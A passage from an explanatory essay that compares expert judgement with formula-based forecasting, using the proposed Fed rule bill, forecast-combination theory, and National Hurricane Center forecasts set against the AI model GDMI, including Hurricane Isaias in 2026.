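Letting experts make small changes may keep them using a good model, but the company forecasts suggest a drawback, since small changes were the ones that often did harm. A tight limit on the size of changes would also rule out the large correction that a broken-leg case requires. The alternative is to allow changes of any size if the experts give a reason for them.

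### Follow or explain

The Federal Reserve Accountability and Transparency Act, a 2014 bill, proposed applying a version of this idea to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The House of Representatives passed a revised version in 2015 and another in 2017 as part of a larger financial bill, but neither became law.

Under the 2015 bill, the Fed's interest-rate committee would have had 48 hours after each meeting to send Congress a rule of its own choosing. The rule had to show how the committee would change interest rates in response to economic data. The committee would also have had to explain any difference between that rule and a benchmark based on one that the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

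interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% above that level, the benchmark rate is 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 6%. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would have checked whether the Fed had complied.

Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, told Congress in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be a "grave mistake". In a letter to House leaders the next year, she argued that following a simple rule after the financial crisis would have led to higher unemployment. She also warned that the audits would expose interest-rate decisions to political pressure. The bill's supporters, including its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, and Taylor himself, replied that the Fed would write its own rule and could change it or depart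 from it as long as it explained why.

The bill's supporters had a point about its text, which did not force the Fed to set the rate that any formula produced. Yellen's worry about audits is harder to dismiss. A committee may follow a rule it has good reason to reject if hostile politicians judge its explanations, but the requirement to explain may change very little if nobody judges them. Sentencing in US federal courts is a warning about weak rules. Guidelines introduced in the 1980s narrowed the differences between judges, but they became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its previous level, and that the judges were happier.

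The bills also took Meehl's argument beyond his evidence. His comparisons scored both kinds of prediction against a known outcome, such as whether a parolee offended again. Taylor's rule recommends an interest rate, and nobody can observe afterwards what the right rate would have been. Even the output gap it uses is an estimate that economists may revise years later. A follow-or-explain rule would be easier to test on forecasts, because evaluators can check those against what happened.

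### From single judges to committees

Most of the evidence for following the model concerns people who judge alone. A committee has an advantage over them, because its members' errors partly cancel out when someone averages their forecasts. If *n* unbiased members each have an error variance *V*, and *r* is the correlation between any two members' errors, the mean squared error of their average is

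*V* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

In the wind speed example, *V* was 125 and the formula scored 50. Three such forecasters with unrelated errors would score about 42 together and beat the formula. But members who read the same guidance and hear the same briefing probably make similar mistakes. If *r* is 0.5, a committee of nine scores about 69, and adding more members could never bring it below 62.5. A noisy committee may therefore gain more if its members write down their forecasts before they talk than if it adds members.

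The closest example to a committee in Dawes's table is the University of Oregon admissions panel, whose average ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the students' later success. Because that figure comes from just 23 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, a range that includes the 0.48 for equal weights. The panel had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings of them probably varied less than its ratings of all applicants, which would tend to lower the correlation.

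Hurricane forecasters also learn the size of their errors within days, while a prison psychiatrist may never learn what happened to a parolee. Quick feedback should help, but it may not be enough. In the ellipse experiment, people were told the correct value after every trial, yet their estimates had a correlation of only 0.84 with the correct values, compared with 0.97 for a model that weighted the ellipse's features equally. However, the task was artificial, and the relationship between an ellipse's features and its value never changed.

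Formulas are most likely to succeed in stable conditions like these, which standing committees can't count on. Critics raised a related objection to Dawes, that the studies predicted short-term outcomes and experts might do better on distant ones. He replied that formulas would then have to get worse much faster than experts as outcomes became more distant, and that his critics had had 25 years to produce an example. It is just as fair to ask for an example from anyone who argues that experts do better when a new virus or an energy shock upsets the old patterns.

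## The case for combining forecasts by formula

If a forecaster and a model make different mistakes, the average of their forecasts can be more accurate than either one, for the same reason that a committee can be more accurate than a single forecaster. On the third view, a fixed rule should therefore combine the forecasts, and experts should choose which forecasts to include and when to review the rule.

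The National Hurricane Center uses formulas to compute several combined forecasts, called consensus aids, but its forecasters treat them as guidance and can depart from them.

### How much weight each forecast deserves

The economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). If forecast 1 gets a weight of *w* and forecast 2 gets the rest, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

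*w*²s₁² + (1 − *w*)²s₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*s₁s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors, and *r* is the correlation between those errors. The total is smallest at the point where a slight change in *w* no longer alters it, which gives

*w* = (s₂² − *r*s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2*r*s₁s₂)

Cangialosi and colleagues made 135 like-for-like comparisons of Atlantic track forecasts for 48 hours ahead in 2025. The official forecast missed by 49.2 nautical miles on average and GDMI by 41.4. The table uses this example to show how the best weights for combining the two forecasts depend on the correlation between their errors.

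| Correlation of errors | Weight on official forecast | Weight on GDMI | Combined error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 31.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 38.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 40.6 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 1 | 41.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 41.0 |

These calculations use mean errors in place of standard deviations. This changes the weights little if the two error distributions have a similar shape, because the weights depend only on the ratio of s₁ to s₂.

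The official forecast gets a positive weight only if *r* is below 41.4/49.2, or about 0.84. Above that, its weight is negative, because when both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and the official one misses by more, the best guess lies beyond GDMI's forecast, on the side away from the official one. A cautious user would probably set the weight to zero instead.

### What an expert adds after seeing the model

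A forecaster who can see GDMI's track will tend to draw the official track near it and so repeat some of its mistakes. That raises *r* and reduces the gain from combining the forecasts. If a forecaster never saw GDMI and missed by 80 miles on average, but made mistakes unrelated to the model's, the formula would give that forecast a weight of 0.21, and the combined error would fall to about 37 miles. Combining GDMI with the much more accurate official forecast would reduce the error only to 40.6 miles if *r* were 0.7.

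No real forecaster would be that independent, since everyone starts from much the same observations of the storm. A forecaster who looks at the model is already combining forecasts informally, and may do it well. But the forecaster may rely heavily on GDMI one day and hardly at all the next, and a formula with fixed weights can't correct for that. The Center could ask forecasters to record a track before they look at GDMI, then combine that track with the model's. This would add work to a six-hourly routine, so it would make sense to calculate *r* from past forecasts first to see how much there is to gain.

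The same reasoning applies to combining models. A model that is no better than the rest can still improve a combined forecast if it makes different mistakes. DeMaria and colleagues (2024) found that adding AI models to the Center's consensus cut track errors by up to 11% at longer lead times.

### Simple and corrected consensus

The Center's simple consensus aids give every model the same weight. The main one for track, called TVCA in the Atlantic, averages up to six models and needs at least two, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. An intermediate version for wind speed gives five hurricane models double weight.

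HCCA, one of the two aids that the Isaias forecaster relied on, is a "corrected" consensus. It uses a training set of past forecasts to set each model's weight and to estimate how far each model tends to err in one direction. Suppose model A puts a storm 60 miles east of a reference point and model B puts it 10 miles east. A simple average gives 35 miles. If A's past forecasts have been 20 miles too far east on average and B's have had no bias, the corrected positions are 40 and 10 miles. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10, or 31 miles.

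Because of these corrections, HCCA's forecast can fall outside the range of its inputs. That seems to help when a storm strengthens abruptly and every model underestimates the increase.

The Center introduced HCCA in 2015. *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018) reports that HCCA was the most skilful model that season for Atlantic track up to 48 hours ahead. On average, it gave the most weight in its track forecasts to the main European model and the mean of the American global ensemble. When the developers reran HCCA on storms from 2011 to 2015 to measure the effect of each input, the European model contributed most to its track skill. According to a presentation by Franklin (2018), by 2018 the training sets updated automatically in real time and forecasters were citing HCCA in about a third of their Atlantic discussions.

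Bias corrections work only if the bias persists. From 2020 to 2024, the official 48-hour position forecasts had an average bias of just 4 miles to the north-northwest. In 2025 the bias was 23 miles to the northeast, so a correction learned from the earlier years would have been almost useless.

### When equal weights do better

Learned weights often predict less accurately than equal ones, as they did in most of Dawes's comparisons. They ought to do better, since equal weights are always among the options that can be learned. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces similar findings back to the early 1980s.

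The usual explanation is again that fitted weights are unstable when cases are few. In the Bates and Granger formula, using a weight that differs from the best one by *d* raises the mean squared error by

*d*² × (s₁² + s₂² − 2*r*s₁s₂)

In the hurricane example with *r* at 0.5, the best weight on the official forecast is 0.33. Equal weights miss this by 0.17, which raises the combined error only from 38.5 to 39.3 miles. Learned weights do better on average only if they are typically within 0.17 of the best value. By the standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression coefficient, that takes about 25 unrelated cases. But the 135 forecasts came from only about 11 storms, and a rule that combines more models has more weights to estimate.

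If the best weights are already close to equal, there is even less to gain from learning them. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis (2009) with showing that a simple average can then beat estimated weights. Learned weights also rely on past accuracy, which can be a poor guide to which model to trust after a sudden change in the economy. A central bank with a record as short as the Bank of England's has good reason to start with equal weights.

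An evaluator may struggle to show that one set of weights is better than another, even when it is. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same models, uncertainty about the models can easily be large enough to hide the effect of different weights.

Hurricane forecasts don't clearly show whether learned weights beat equal ones. At 120 hours in the 2025 Atlantic season, two corrected consensus forecasts with learned weights, HCCA and the Florida State Super Ensemble, missed by an average of 162 and 229 miles, while the equal-weighted TVCA missed by 190. Over 2023–25, TVCA was slightly better than HCCA at the longer lead times. For wind speed 48 hours ahead in 2025, HCCA and the equal-weighted aid were practically tied, with errors of 14.9 and 15.0 knots.

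Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026), in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, tested several rules for combining forecasts on 138 intense storms from 2016 to 2024. They used ensembles, in which a weather service runs its model many times with slight variations. Dropping the 20% of runs with the worst past records raised or lowered the error by less than 2%. This is weak evidence against learned weights in general, because runs of the same model may not have the lasting differences in quality that different models often have.

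A more ambitious rule used machine learning to correct the ensemble's average track for a storm. It cut errors by 23% at lead times of 54 to 96 hours but raised them by 13% at up to 48 hours. It also made the forecast worse in most individual cases, so the average improvement at the longer lead times came from large gains in a minority of them.

### When a new model leaps ahead

Opponents of a fixed rule can point to GDMI, an AI model. In June 2026, a year after forecasters began using AI guidance, the Center's list of HCCA's inputs still included no AI models. A formula that learns from past forecasts can't give a sensible weight to a model that has made hardly any.

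A simple average avoids this problem because it can include a new model that has no training record, and TVCA's list already included GDMI. But equal weights limit how much an outstanding new model can improve the forecast. Suppose the average of TVCA's other five members has a 48-hour error of 60.1 miles, as TVCA itself did in 2025, and its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with GDMI's. Giving GDMI one-sixth of the weight would reduce the error to about 55 miles, while using GDMI alone would reduce it to 41.4.

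Supporters of formulas reply that experts also take time to learn how far to trust a new model. The hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, recalls that for most of 2025 forecasters did not know how much weight to give the AI model GDMI. Developers can also run a new model on past storms to give the formula data to learn from. With an AI model, they have to leave out any storm used in its training. GDMI's main training data cover 1979 to 2018, so only more recent seasons can give a fair test.

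Another answer is to use observations of the current storm. Wang and colleagues waited 24 hours, then dropped the 20% of ensemble runs that were farthest from the storm's actual position. This reduced errors by 11% between 24 and 48 hours, but by only 2% beyond four days. A formula can also rely more on recent seasons, but its weights are then based on fewer cases and so are less reliable.

The remaining option is for experts to change the formula. The Center reviews the make-up of its consensus aids before each season. In April 2026, CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), from a research institute that works with the Center, reported that GDMI's performance had prompted work to add it to both HCCA and the simple aids. Experts could make such changes without adjusting individual forecasts, but they would need to set the review dates, or the size of error that triggers a review, in advance. Otherwise,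 they could override any forecast they disliked by rewriting the formula.

An older combination can still be very good. By early September 2026, the newer model, GDMI, was well ahead on track, but HCCA, the older combination, had the best record for wind speed, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It would be rash to abandon HCCA for both track and wind speed because a newer model had overtaken it on track.

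### When nobody believes the average

Averaging can also produce a forecast that makes no sense. Suppose a storm will pass either 100 miles west of a city or 100 miles east of it, depending on whether an approaching weather system catches it. If the models give the western track a 60% chance, their average track runs 20 miles west of the city, where nobody expects the storm to go.

Whether that is a bad forecast depends partly on how it is scored. The average track misses by 80 miles if the storm goes west and by 120 if it goes east, or 96 miles on average. Always choosing the western track misses by 200 miles 40% of the time, or 80 miles on average. By the Center's usual measure, the average miss, always choosing west is therefore better, and any forecaster who picks the right side more than 52% of the time will beat the average track. If the score is the squared error, which gives big misses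 more weight, the forecaster has to be right more than 76% of the time. Bates and Granger's weights minimize squared error, so their formula favours the average track even though the storm will never follow it.

One remedy is to leave out the outliers. The most consistent rule that Wang and colleagues tested drops the fifth of runs farthest from the centre of the ensemble and averages the rest. It reduced track errors by 21.5% in the third of cases where the runs disagreed most, and made almost no difference in the others. It would help much less with the storm above, because the eastern track has 40% of the support and isn't an outlier. A rule that sorted runs into clusters and discarded the small ones reduced errors by only 0.5% when disagreement was high, possibly because the storm sometimes took a track that only a minority of runs had predicted.

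When a storm has two possible tracks, it is better to combine the models' probabilities than their predicted positions. This method is called a linear pool. If one model gives the western track a 70% chance and another gives it 50%, equal weights make it 60% and leave 40% for the eastern track. If evacuating costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, officials on both sides should evacuate, because each track's probability is above 5%.

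Manufacturers can't make a vaccine from the average of two viruses, so vaccine committees would have to use probabilities. A formula could combine several models' estimates of how likely each group of viruses is to dominate next winter, but the committee would still have to choose a strain.

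## Do hurricane forecasters still improve on the best model?

Hurricane forecasters no longer improve on the best model's track forecasts on average. GDMI beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025 and was further ahead in preliminary scores for 2026. The forecasters' wind speed forecasts are about as good as GDMI's or slightly better. The comparison is a demanding test of their judgement, because they normally see the model's forecast before they issue their own and could copy it.

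### From observations to an official forecast

The Center starts a forecast at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and releases it three hours later. The Isaias forecast released at 4 a.m. U.S. Central time on 8 October 2026 therefore started at 06:00 UTC, and its 12-hour position was for 18:00 UTC.

Forecasters first have to work out a storm's position and strength. According to the National Hurricane Center discussion, an Air Force Reserve crew had dropped an instrument into the southwest side of Isaias and found winds averaging 76 knots in the lowest 150 metres, enough for the Center to upgrade the storm to a hurricane. A second aircraft then used radar to measure winds of up to 80 knots at a height of 500 metres. An experimental method for converting that measurement to a surface wind speed supported an estimate of 70 knots.

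The forecaster then turns to the guidance. The Center calls a model "early" if its forecast is ready in time and "late" if it isn't. The main American global model is late, so forecasters use a shifted, early version of its previous run, here the one from midnight. If that run had put Isaias 15 miles too far west by 06:00, every later position would move 15 miles east. The shift removes the error that has already appeared, but if the model still moves the storm too far west, the later positions will again be too far west. The consensus aids combine these early versions.

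Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, expected high pressure near the Bahamas to build westward while a trough over the northern Gulf coast strengthened, which would turn Isaias north. Papin kept the track very close to the previous one, relying on GDMI and HCCA, and put the wind forecast near the top of the guidance, again close to those two aids. Papin finished by writing and signing a discussion that gave these reasons. The next cycle began three hours after its release.

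### Track forecasts in 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues published the Center's scores for 2025 on 30 March 2026. The main comparison includes only models that were available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every lead time. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles, with both forecasters scored on the same cases. GDMI was not available early in the season, so the table excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

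| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: cases | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: GDMI | Eastern Pacific: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
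| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI did best relative to the official forecast between one and three days ahead. Its average error was 18% smaller at 72 hours, but it was only slightly ahead at 96 hours, and the forecasters led by about 3% at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were slightly better up to 24 hours, but GDMI's average error was 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120.

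The contrast between the two oceans may be chance, because there were so few storms at the longer lead times. GDMI's overall advantage is harder to dismiss as chance, since it was ahead at every lead time when the two sets of cases were pooled, by 12% at 48 hours, 17% at 72 and 6% at 120.

In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters set accuracy records at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, with errors 15% to 30% below their averages for the previous five years. GDMI was still much more accurate at the longer lead times.

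Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours, which is a fair description of the skill scores. At 48 hours, GDMI had a skill of 78% on these cases and the official forecasts had 74%. But both had so much less error than the CLIPER5 baseline that this small difference in skill means GDMI's error was about a sixth smaller than the forecasters'.

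These scores contradict Wallace Hogsett's statement to the National Weather Service that the official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". His statement had long been true, but one new model, GDMI, had just overturned it. GDMI averages many runs, but the Center's own report counts it as an individual model. The official track forecast beat every other individual model in the comparison at every lead time in both oceans. Over the 2023 to 2025 Atlantic seasons, it also had more skill than any individual model that ran in all three. The best of those, the European model, had about 5% less skill than the official forecast at most lead times.

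### What the forecasters added to the guidance

The official forecast's error fell between those of GDMI and HCCA in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight lead times in both oceans. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, for instance, GDMI missed by 41.4 miles, the official forecast by 49.2 and HCCA by 52.5. This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters gave some weight to GDMI but still relied heavily on the older aids.

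The point halfway between GDMI's position and HCCA's would have been a better forecast than the official track in at least 14 of the 16 comparisons. This midpoint can never be farther from the storm than the average of the two aids' distances, so at 48 hours in the Atlantic it would have missed by at most (41.4 + 52.5)/2, or 47.0 miles, and by less whenever the aids missed on opposite sides. In the other two comparisons, at 96 hours in the Atlantic and 12 hours in the eastern Pacific, the midpoint might have done better or worse than the official track.

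Nobody could have known before the 2025 season to average these two aids, because GDMI was new. A rule chosen after the results are in will always look good. But the calculation rules out one defence of the official forecast, that forecasters were getting more out of the guidance than a formula could. In 2025 the formula would usually have made their forecasts more accurate, and otherwise only slightly less. By October 2026 forecasters could choose this pair without hindsight, since Papin was already relying on exactly these two aids for Isaias.

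The Center's track forecasts for the Atlantic are more accurate when coastal watches or warnings are in effect in the United States. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra observations, mainly from aircraft, that are available for such storms. The same observations also improve the models' starting conditions, so the better official forecasts don't show that people added anything. Dan Brown argues that forecasters know things about a storm's current structure that an algorithm misses. To test this, evaluators would have to check whether the official forecast improves more than GDMI does when an aircraft is in the storm.

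### Wind speed and sudden strengthening

The forecasters did better on wind. In the Atlantic in 2025, their average error was within 1.5 knots of GDMI's at every lead time. Their error was smaller at 12 hours, at 6.1 knots against 7.1, and slightly smaller at 24, 96 and 120 hours. GDMI's was smaller from 36 to 60 hours, and the two tied at 72. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had the smaller error at every lead time, including 10.3 knots against 11.5 at 48 hours and 14.2 against 16.7 at 120.

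The forecasters' clear advantage on wind at 12 hours in the Atlantic fits Brown's argument that fresh observations should help most when the storm has had little time to change. The eastern Pacific results fit it less well, because the forecasters' largest percentage lead there came at 60 hours. The forecasters also had no similar advantage on track at 12 hours in either ocean. GDMI may simply be worse at forecasting wind than track, leaving forecasters more room to improve on it by using other models. Some of those models also beat the forecasters. HAFS-A, an American physics-based hurricane model, had smaller wind errors than the official forecast at 96 and 120 hours in the eastern Pacific.

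The strongest evidence that forecasters still improve on the best model concerns rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A storm that does this shortly before landfall can leave people too little time to escape. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually large share.

An average error is a poor way to judge forecasts of a rare event, since someone who never predicts one will usually be right. The Center therefore uses the critical success index:

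critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose a forecaster predicts 15 episodes, 10 of which happen, and misses another 10. The forecaster has detected half of the 20 episodes, but the index is 10/(10 + 10 + 5), or 0.4, because it also counts the five false alarms. The index does not include correct forecasts that no episode will happen.

In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official forecasts detected more episodes and had a higher critical success index than the models compared with them, in both oceans. The official wind errors in these cases were also lower than the models' at almost every lead time in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, some consensus aids and hurricane models did better beyond 36 hours, though there were few cases, and the forecasters still tended to predict too little strengthening.

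This is good evidence that experts can correct a known weakness in their guidance. Models had long tended to underestimate these episodes, and a forecaster who knows that can forecast more strengthening than any model does. But the result provides little evidence about GDMI, which the Center first used in the last of the three seasons. A formula can also be trained to correct a persistent bias, as HCCA is, so the forecasters' advantage may not last.

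### The 2026 season

GDMI's strong first season may have been partly luck. When evaluators pick the best of a dozen models after the season, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good, and it will probably do less well the next year. The 2026 season was a better test because everyone knew in advance which model to watch.

Local 10 published preliminary scores that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, had compiled for all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. GDMI had smaller track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model. At five days, its error was as much as 30% smaller than the official one. In mid-October, Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that GDMI was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both oceans.

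The size of the gap is surprising, since forecasters knew by then how well GDMI had done in 2025. The National Hurricane Center had added it to some of its consensus aids, and forecasters were using it routinely. In an August discussion of Iselle, a storm in the eastern Pacific, for example, the Center put its official track closest to GDMI and HCCA. Forecasters were relying on the model more, but apparently not as much as its record justified. Still, a 30% advantage in one season and at one lead time could overstate the usual difference, particularly as five-day forecasts are the fewest.

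GDMI's wind forecasts were again about as accurate as the official forecast, but less accurate than HCCA's. A year earlier, in 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well but did much worse on wind. It made storms far too weak, so its wind forecasts were worse than a simple baseline. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applied only to the single-run version of the model, but forecasters generally prefer the ensemble. People still had to find the fault and know which version had been fixed, even if forecasters didn't need to change any of the predicted tracks.

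Tests on earlier storms are consistent with the seasonal scores. EconoTimes reports an evaluation of DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which the average track error at five days was 230 kilometres, 38% less than the 370 kilometres for the European centre's conventional ensemble. But that ensemble is physics-based, and the official forecast usually beats physics-based models too, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the AI model is than the forecasters.

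The final scores for 2026 will probably appear next spring, if the Center keeps to the timetable of its last report. They will contain little evidence about strong Atlantic storms. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with seven hurricanes in an average season. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). A combined score for the year will therefore mostly reflect how well each forecaster predicted Pacific storms.

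### How the forecast for Isaias moved

Isaias shows how forecasters adjust when the best model disagrees with several older ones. The storm formed in the southwestern Gulf on 6 October. The National Hurricane Center expected it to approach the northern Gulf Coast that Friday, 9 October (*Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1*, 2026). On the day it formed, the meteorologist Matt Lanza thought it was most likely to affect the area between Biloxi, Mississippi, and Destin, Florida (*Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast*, 2026).

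The physics-based models favoured the western side of that range or even Louisiana, with a weaker and slower storm. AI models favoured Alabama or the Florida Panhandle and a faster, stronger one. Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. local time on Friday, with winds of 105 miles an hour.

Three official forecasts show the track moving east. Early on 7 October, the forecast track passed near Mobile, Alabama, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a tracking page that republishes the Center's advisories. Papin's forecast a day later crossed the coast close to the Alabama–Florida line. On Friday afternoon, the Center expected landfall near Pensacola, according to a discussion reprinted in *HURRICANE ISAIAS LIKELY TO BE MAJOR HURRICANE WHEN IT STRIKES NEAR PENSACOLA* (2026). The distances below are rough because two of the forecasts give only a nearby city.

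| Official forecast issued (local time) | Time before landfall | Forecast track | Distance west of Destin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October, 4 a.m. | 64 hours | Near Mobile | About 80 nautical miles |
| 8 October, 4 a.m. | 40 hours | Longitude 87.6° west | About 57 nautical miles |
| 9 October, 4 p.m. | 4.5 hours | Near Pensacola | About 37 nautical miles |

The official track moved in the right direction each time, but slowly. Between the first two forecasts in the table, it covered only a little over a quarter of the distance to Destin. In between, on the morning of 7 October, forecasters moved the track east but left it west of both GDMI and HCCA. That evening, they gave those aids more weight.

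Papin's forecast missed by an ordinary distance, close to the 53-mile average for 48-hour forecasts in 2025 and about equal to the radius of the Center's forecast cone at that lead time. Its timing was excellent, since a straight line between its positions for Friday afternoon and early Saturday gives a landfall only about an hour later than the actual one.

GDMI appears to have been better still. Lowry reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company, which found that DeepMind's models predicted landfall three days ahead to within a few hours. They also came closest to predicting its location. The European and American physics-based ensembles put the storm too far west and predicted landfall at least a day late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. The European and American AI ensembles did much better than those two but not as well as DeepMind's.

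Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026 after leaving the Center, where he had led the introduction of AI models. He told Lowry that there seemed to be "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades". HurriLab has a commercial interest in weather technology, and its analysis is preliminary. However, the Center's own discussions confirm the main disagreement between the models and which side had the better record.

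A forecaster who ignored the AI models would clearly have done worse. It is harder to establish how much was lost by not following GDMI completely, because without GDMI's coordinates from the same cycle, Papin's 57-mile miss can't be divided between the model's own error and the forecaster's compromise. By Friday afternoon, the guidance as a whole had settled on the Pensacola area, so the last part of the miss doesn't seem to have come from a forecaster overruling the models.

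The error also affected the warnings less than the track. At 4 a.m. on 8 October, with 40 hours to go, the hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the line between Bay and Gulf counties in Florida, with Destin well inside it. The people who were hit had therefore been warned, though a forecast track farther east might have spared some people in Mississippi a warning. The Center allows for uncertainty so that its warnings cover people even when the central track is off, which limits how much a better track would have helped in this case.

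Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told NPR that its blended wind forecast for Isaias had outperformed DeepMind's model. Such forecasts can involve judgement, as on the final afternoon, when forecasters weighed conflicting readings and settled on winds of about 100 knots, while warning of unusually strong gusts. Aircraft had measured 136 knots at 10,000 feet, which would normally indicate a stronger hurricane, but instruments dropped into the eyewall showed that the winds fell off sharply near the ocean surface and suggested only 90 to 95 knots there. Radar on land gave another set of figures.

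Here the experts had a specific reason to depart from a familiar rule, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. But they were estimating the storm's current strength, which is the starting point for the guidance. Experts can contribute a great deal to that estimate and still be wise not to adjust the forecast that follows.

In 2025, AI models identified Hurricane Melissa's track and strength early. The Center's official forecast also did well, with notably low track errors. Forecasters can evidently benefit from a new model without outperforming it.

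### Accuracy against consistency

Forecasters sometimes deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent. A model's predicted track may move far to the east in one run and back again in the next, while forecasters prefer to change theirs gradually until they are confident that a shift will last. A county that starts an evacuation, cancels it and then starts again may be worse off than one whose forecast was slightly wrong throughout, so the forecast with the lower average error is not necessarily the more useful one.

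The Center measures how much forecasts around four and five days ahead change from one cycle to the next. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were more accurate and notably steadier than HCCA and the American, European and British global models. They were about as accurate as the simple consensus TVCA, and steadier. This comparison didn't include GDMI, so it can't show what forecasters would lose by following that model.

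Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026, offers some evidence. Its expected track had moved sharply east over the previous three days. Local 10 reports that the GDMI model had by far the lowest track errors for the storm, lower even than those of the official forecast. But the model's forecast track jumped around before settling on the eastward trend, while forecasters moved theirs east more steadily.

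Franklin plotted the successive forecasts for Lowell's closest approach to Hawaii. He thought the official forecast "homed in" on the track faster than GDMI and was more consistent about the timing. This can be true even though GDMI had the lower average error, because that average covers every forecast of Lowell at every lead time, while people in Hawaii cared mainly about where the storm would be when it reached them. This is one former official's reading of one storm, but the usual scores don't measure how quickly forecasts settle on a track or how consistent they are about timing.

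Changing the official track gradually can increase forecast errors. Suppose a model's track for a given hour moves 60 miles east, and a forecaster always closes half of the gap between the old official track and the model's latest one. The forecaster will move the official track 30 miles. If the shift is right and the model stays there, the forecaster's errors are 30 miles, then 15, then 7.5, adding up to 60 miles in the long run, while copying the model would have produced no error. If the shift is wrong and the model returns to its old position in the next run, copying the model produces a single error of 60 miles, and the cautious forecaster's errors of 30, 15, 7.5 and so on add up to the same total.

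On average miss, moving halfway never does better in this example and does worse whenever the shift is real, but it avoids the single large mistake. Under a squared-error score, the cautious forecaster does better if the shift has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. The cautious forecaster also never moves the track by more than 30 miles at a time, which may matter more to an emergency manager than either score.

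Isaias shows the drawback of this caution. All the known changes to its forecast track were towards the east, and each still left the official forecast too far west. When changes repeatedly go in the same direction, readers can start to predict the next one, so the current forecast isn't making full use of what forecasters already know. The Center could test for this by checking whether, over many storms, eastward changes tend to follow one another. If they do, forecasters should shift the track faster, but if westward changes follow more often, forecasters are still reacting too strongly to individual model runs.

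A program could also make the forecasts steadier, by closing half of the gap or averaging GDMI's last few runs, and it would do so the same way every time. The wish for steadier forecasts therefore doesn't by itself justify leaving the track to a person. A forecaster would have to do better than the program by recognising which shifts are real, for instance when a new aircraft report explains why the model moved. Franklin's reading of Lowell suggests that this can happen. To find out how often, evaluators could compare the official track's error with that of a smoothed version of GDMI that changes by the same average amount from cycle to cycle.

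The value of a steady forecast also depends on how people respond to it. A smoother track may do little for officials who have already ordered an evacuation, while those still deciding may lose hours if forecasters wait for another model run to confirm a shift. If the model's track jumps east and puts a new stretch of coast at risk, the Center can extend the watch area at once, even if it moves its central track only part of the way.

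## Do experts choose influenza strains better than prediction models?

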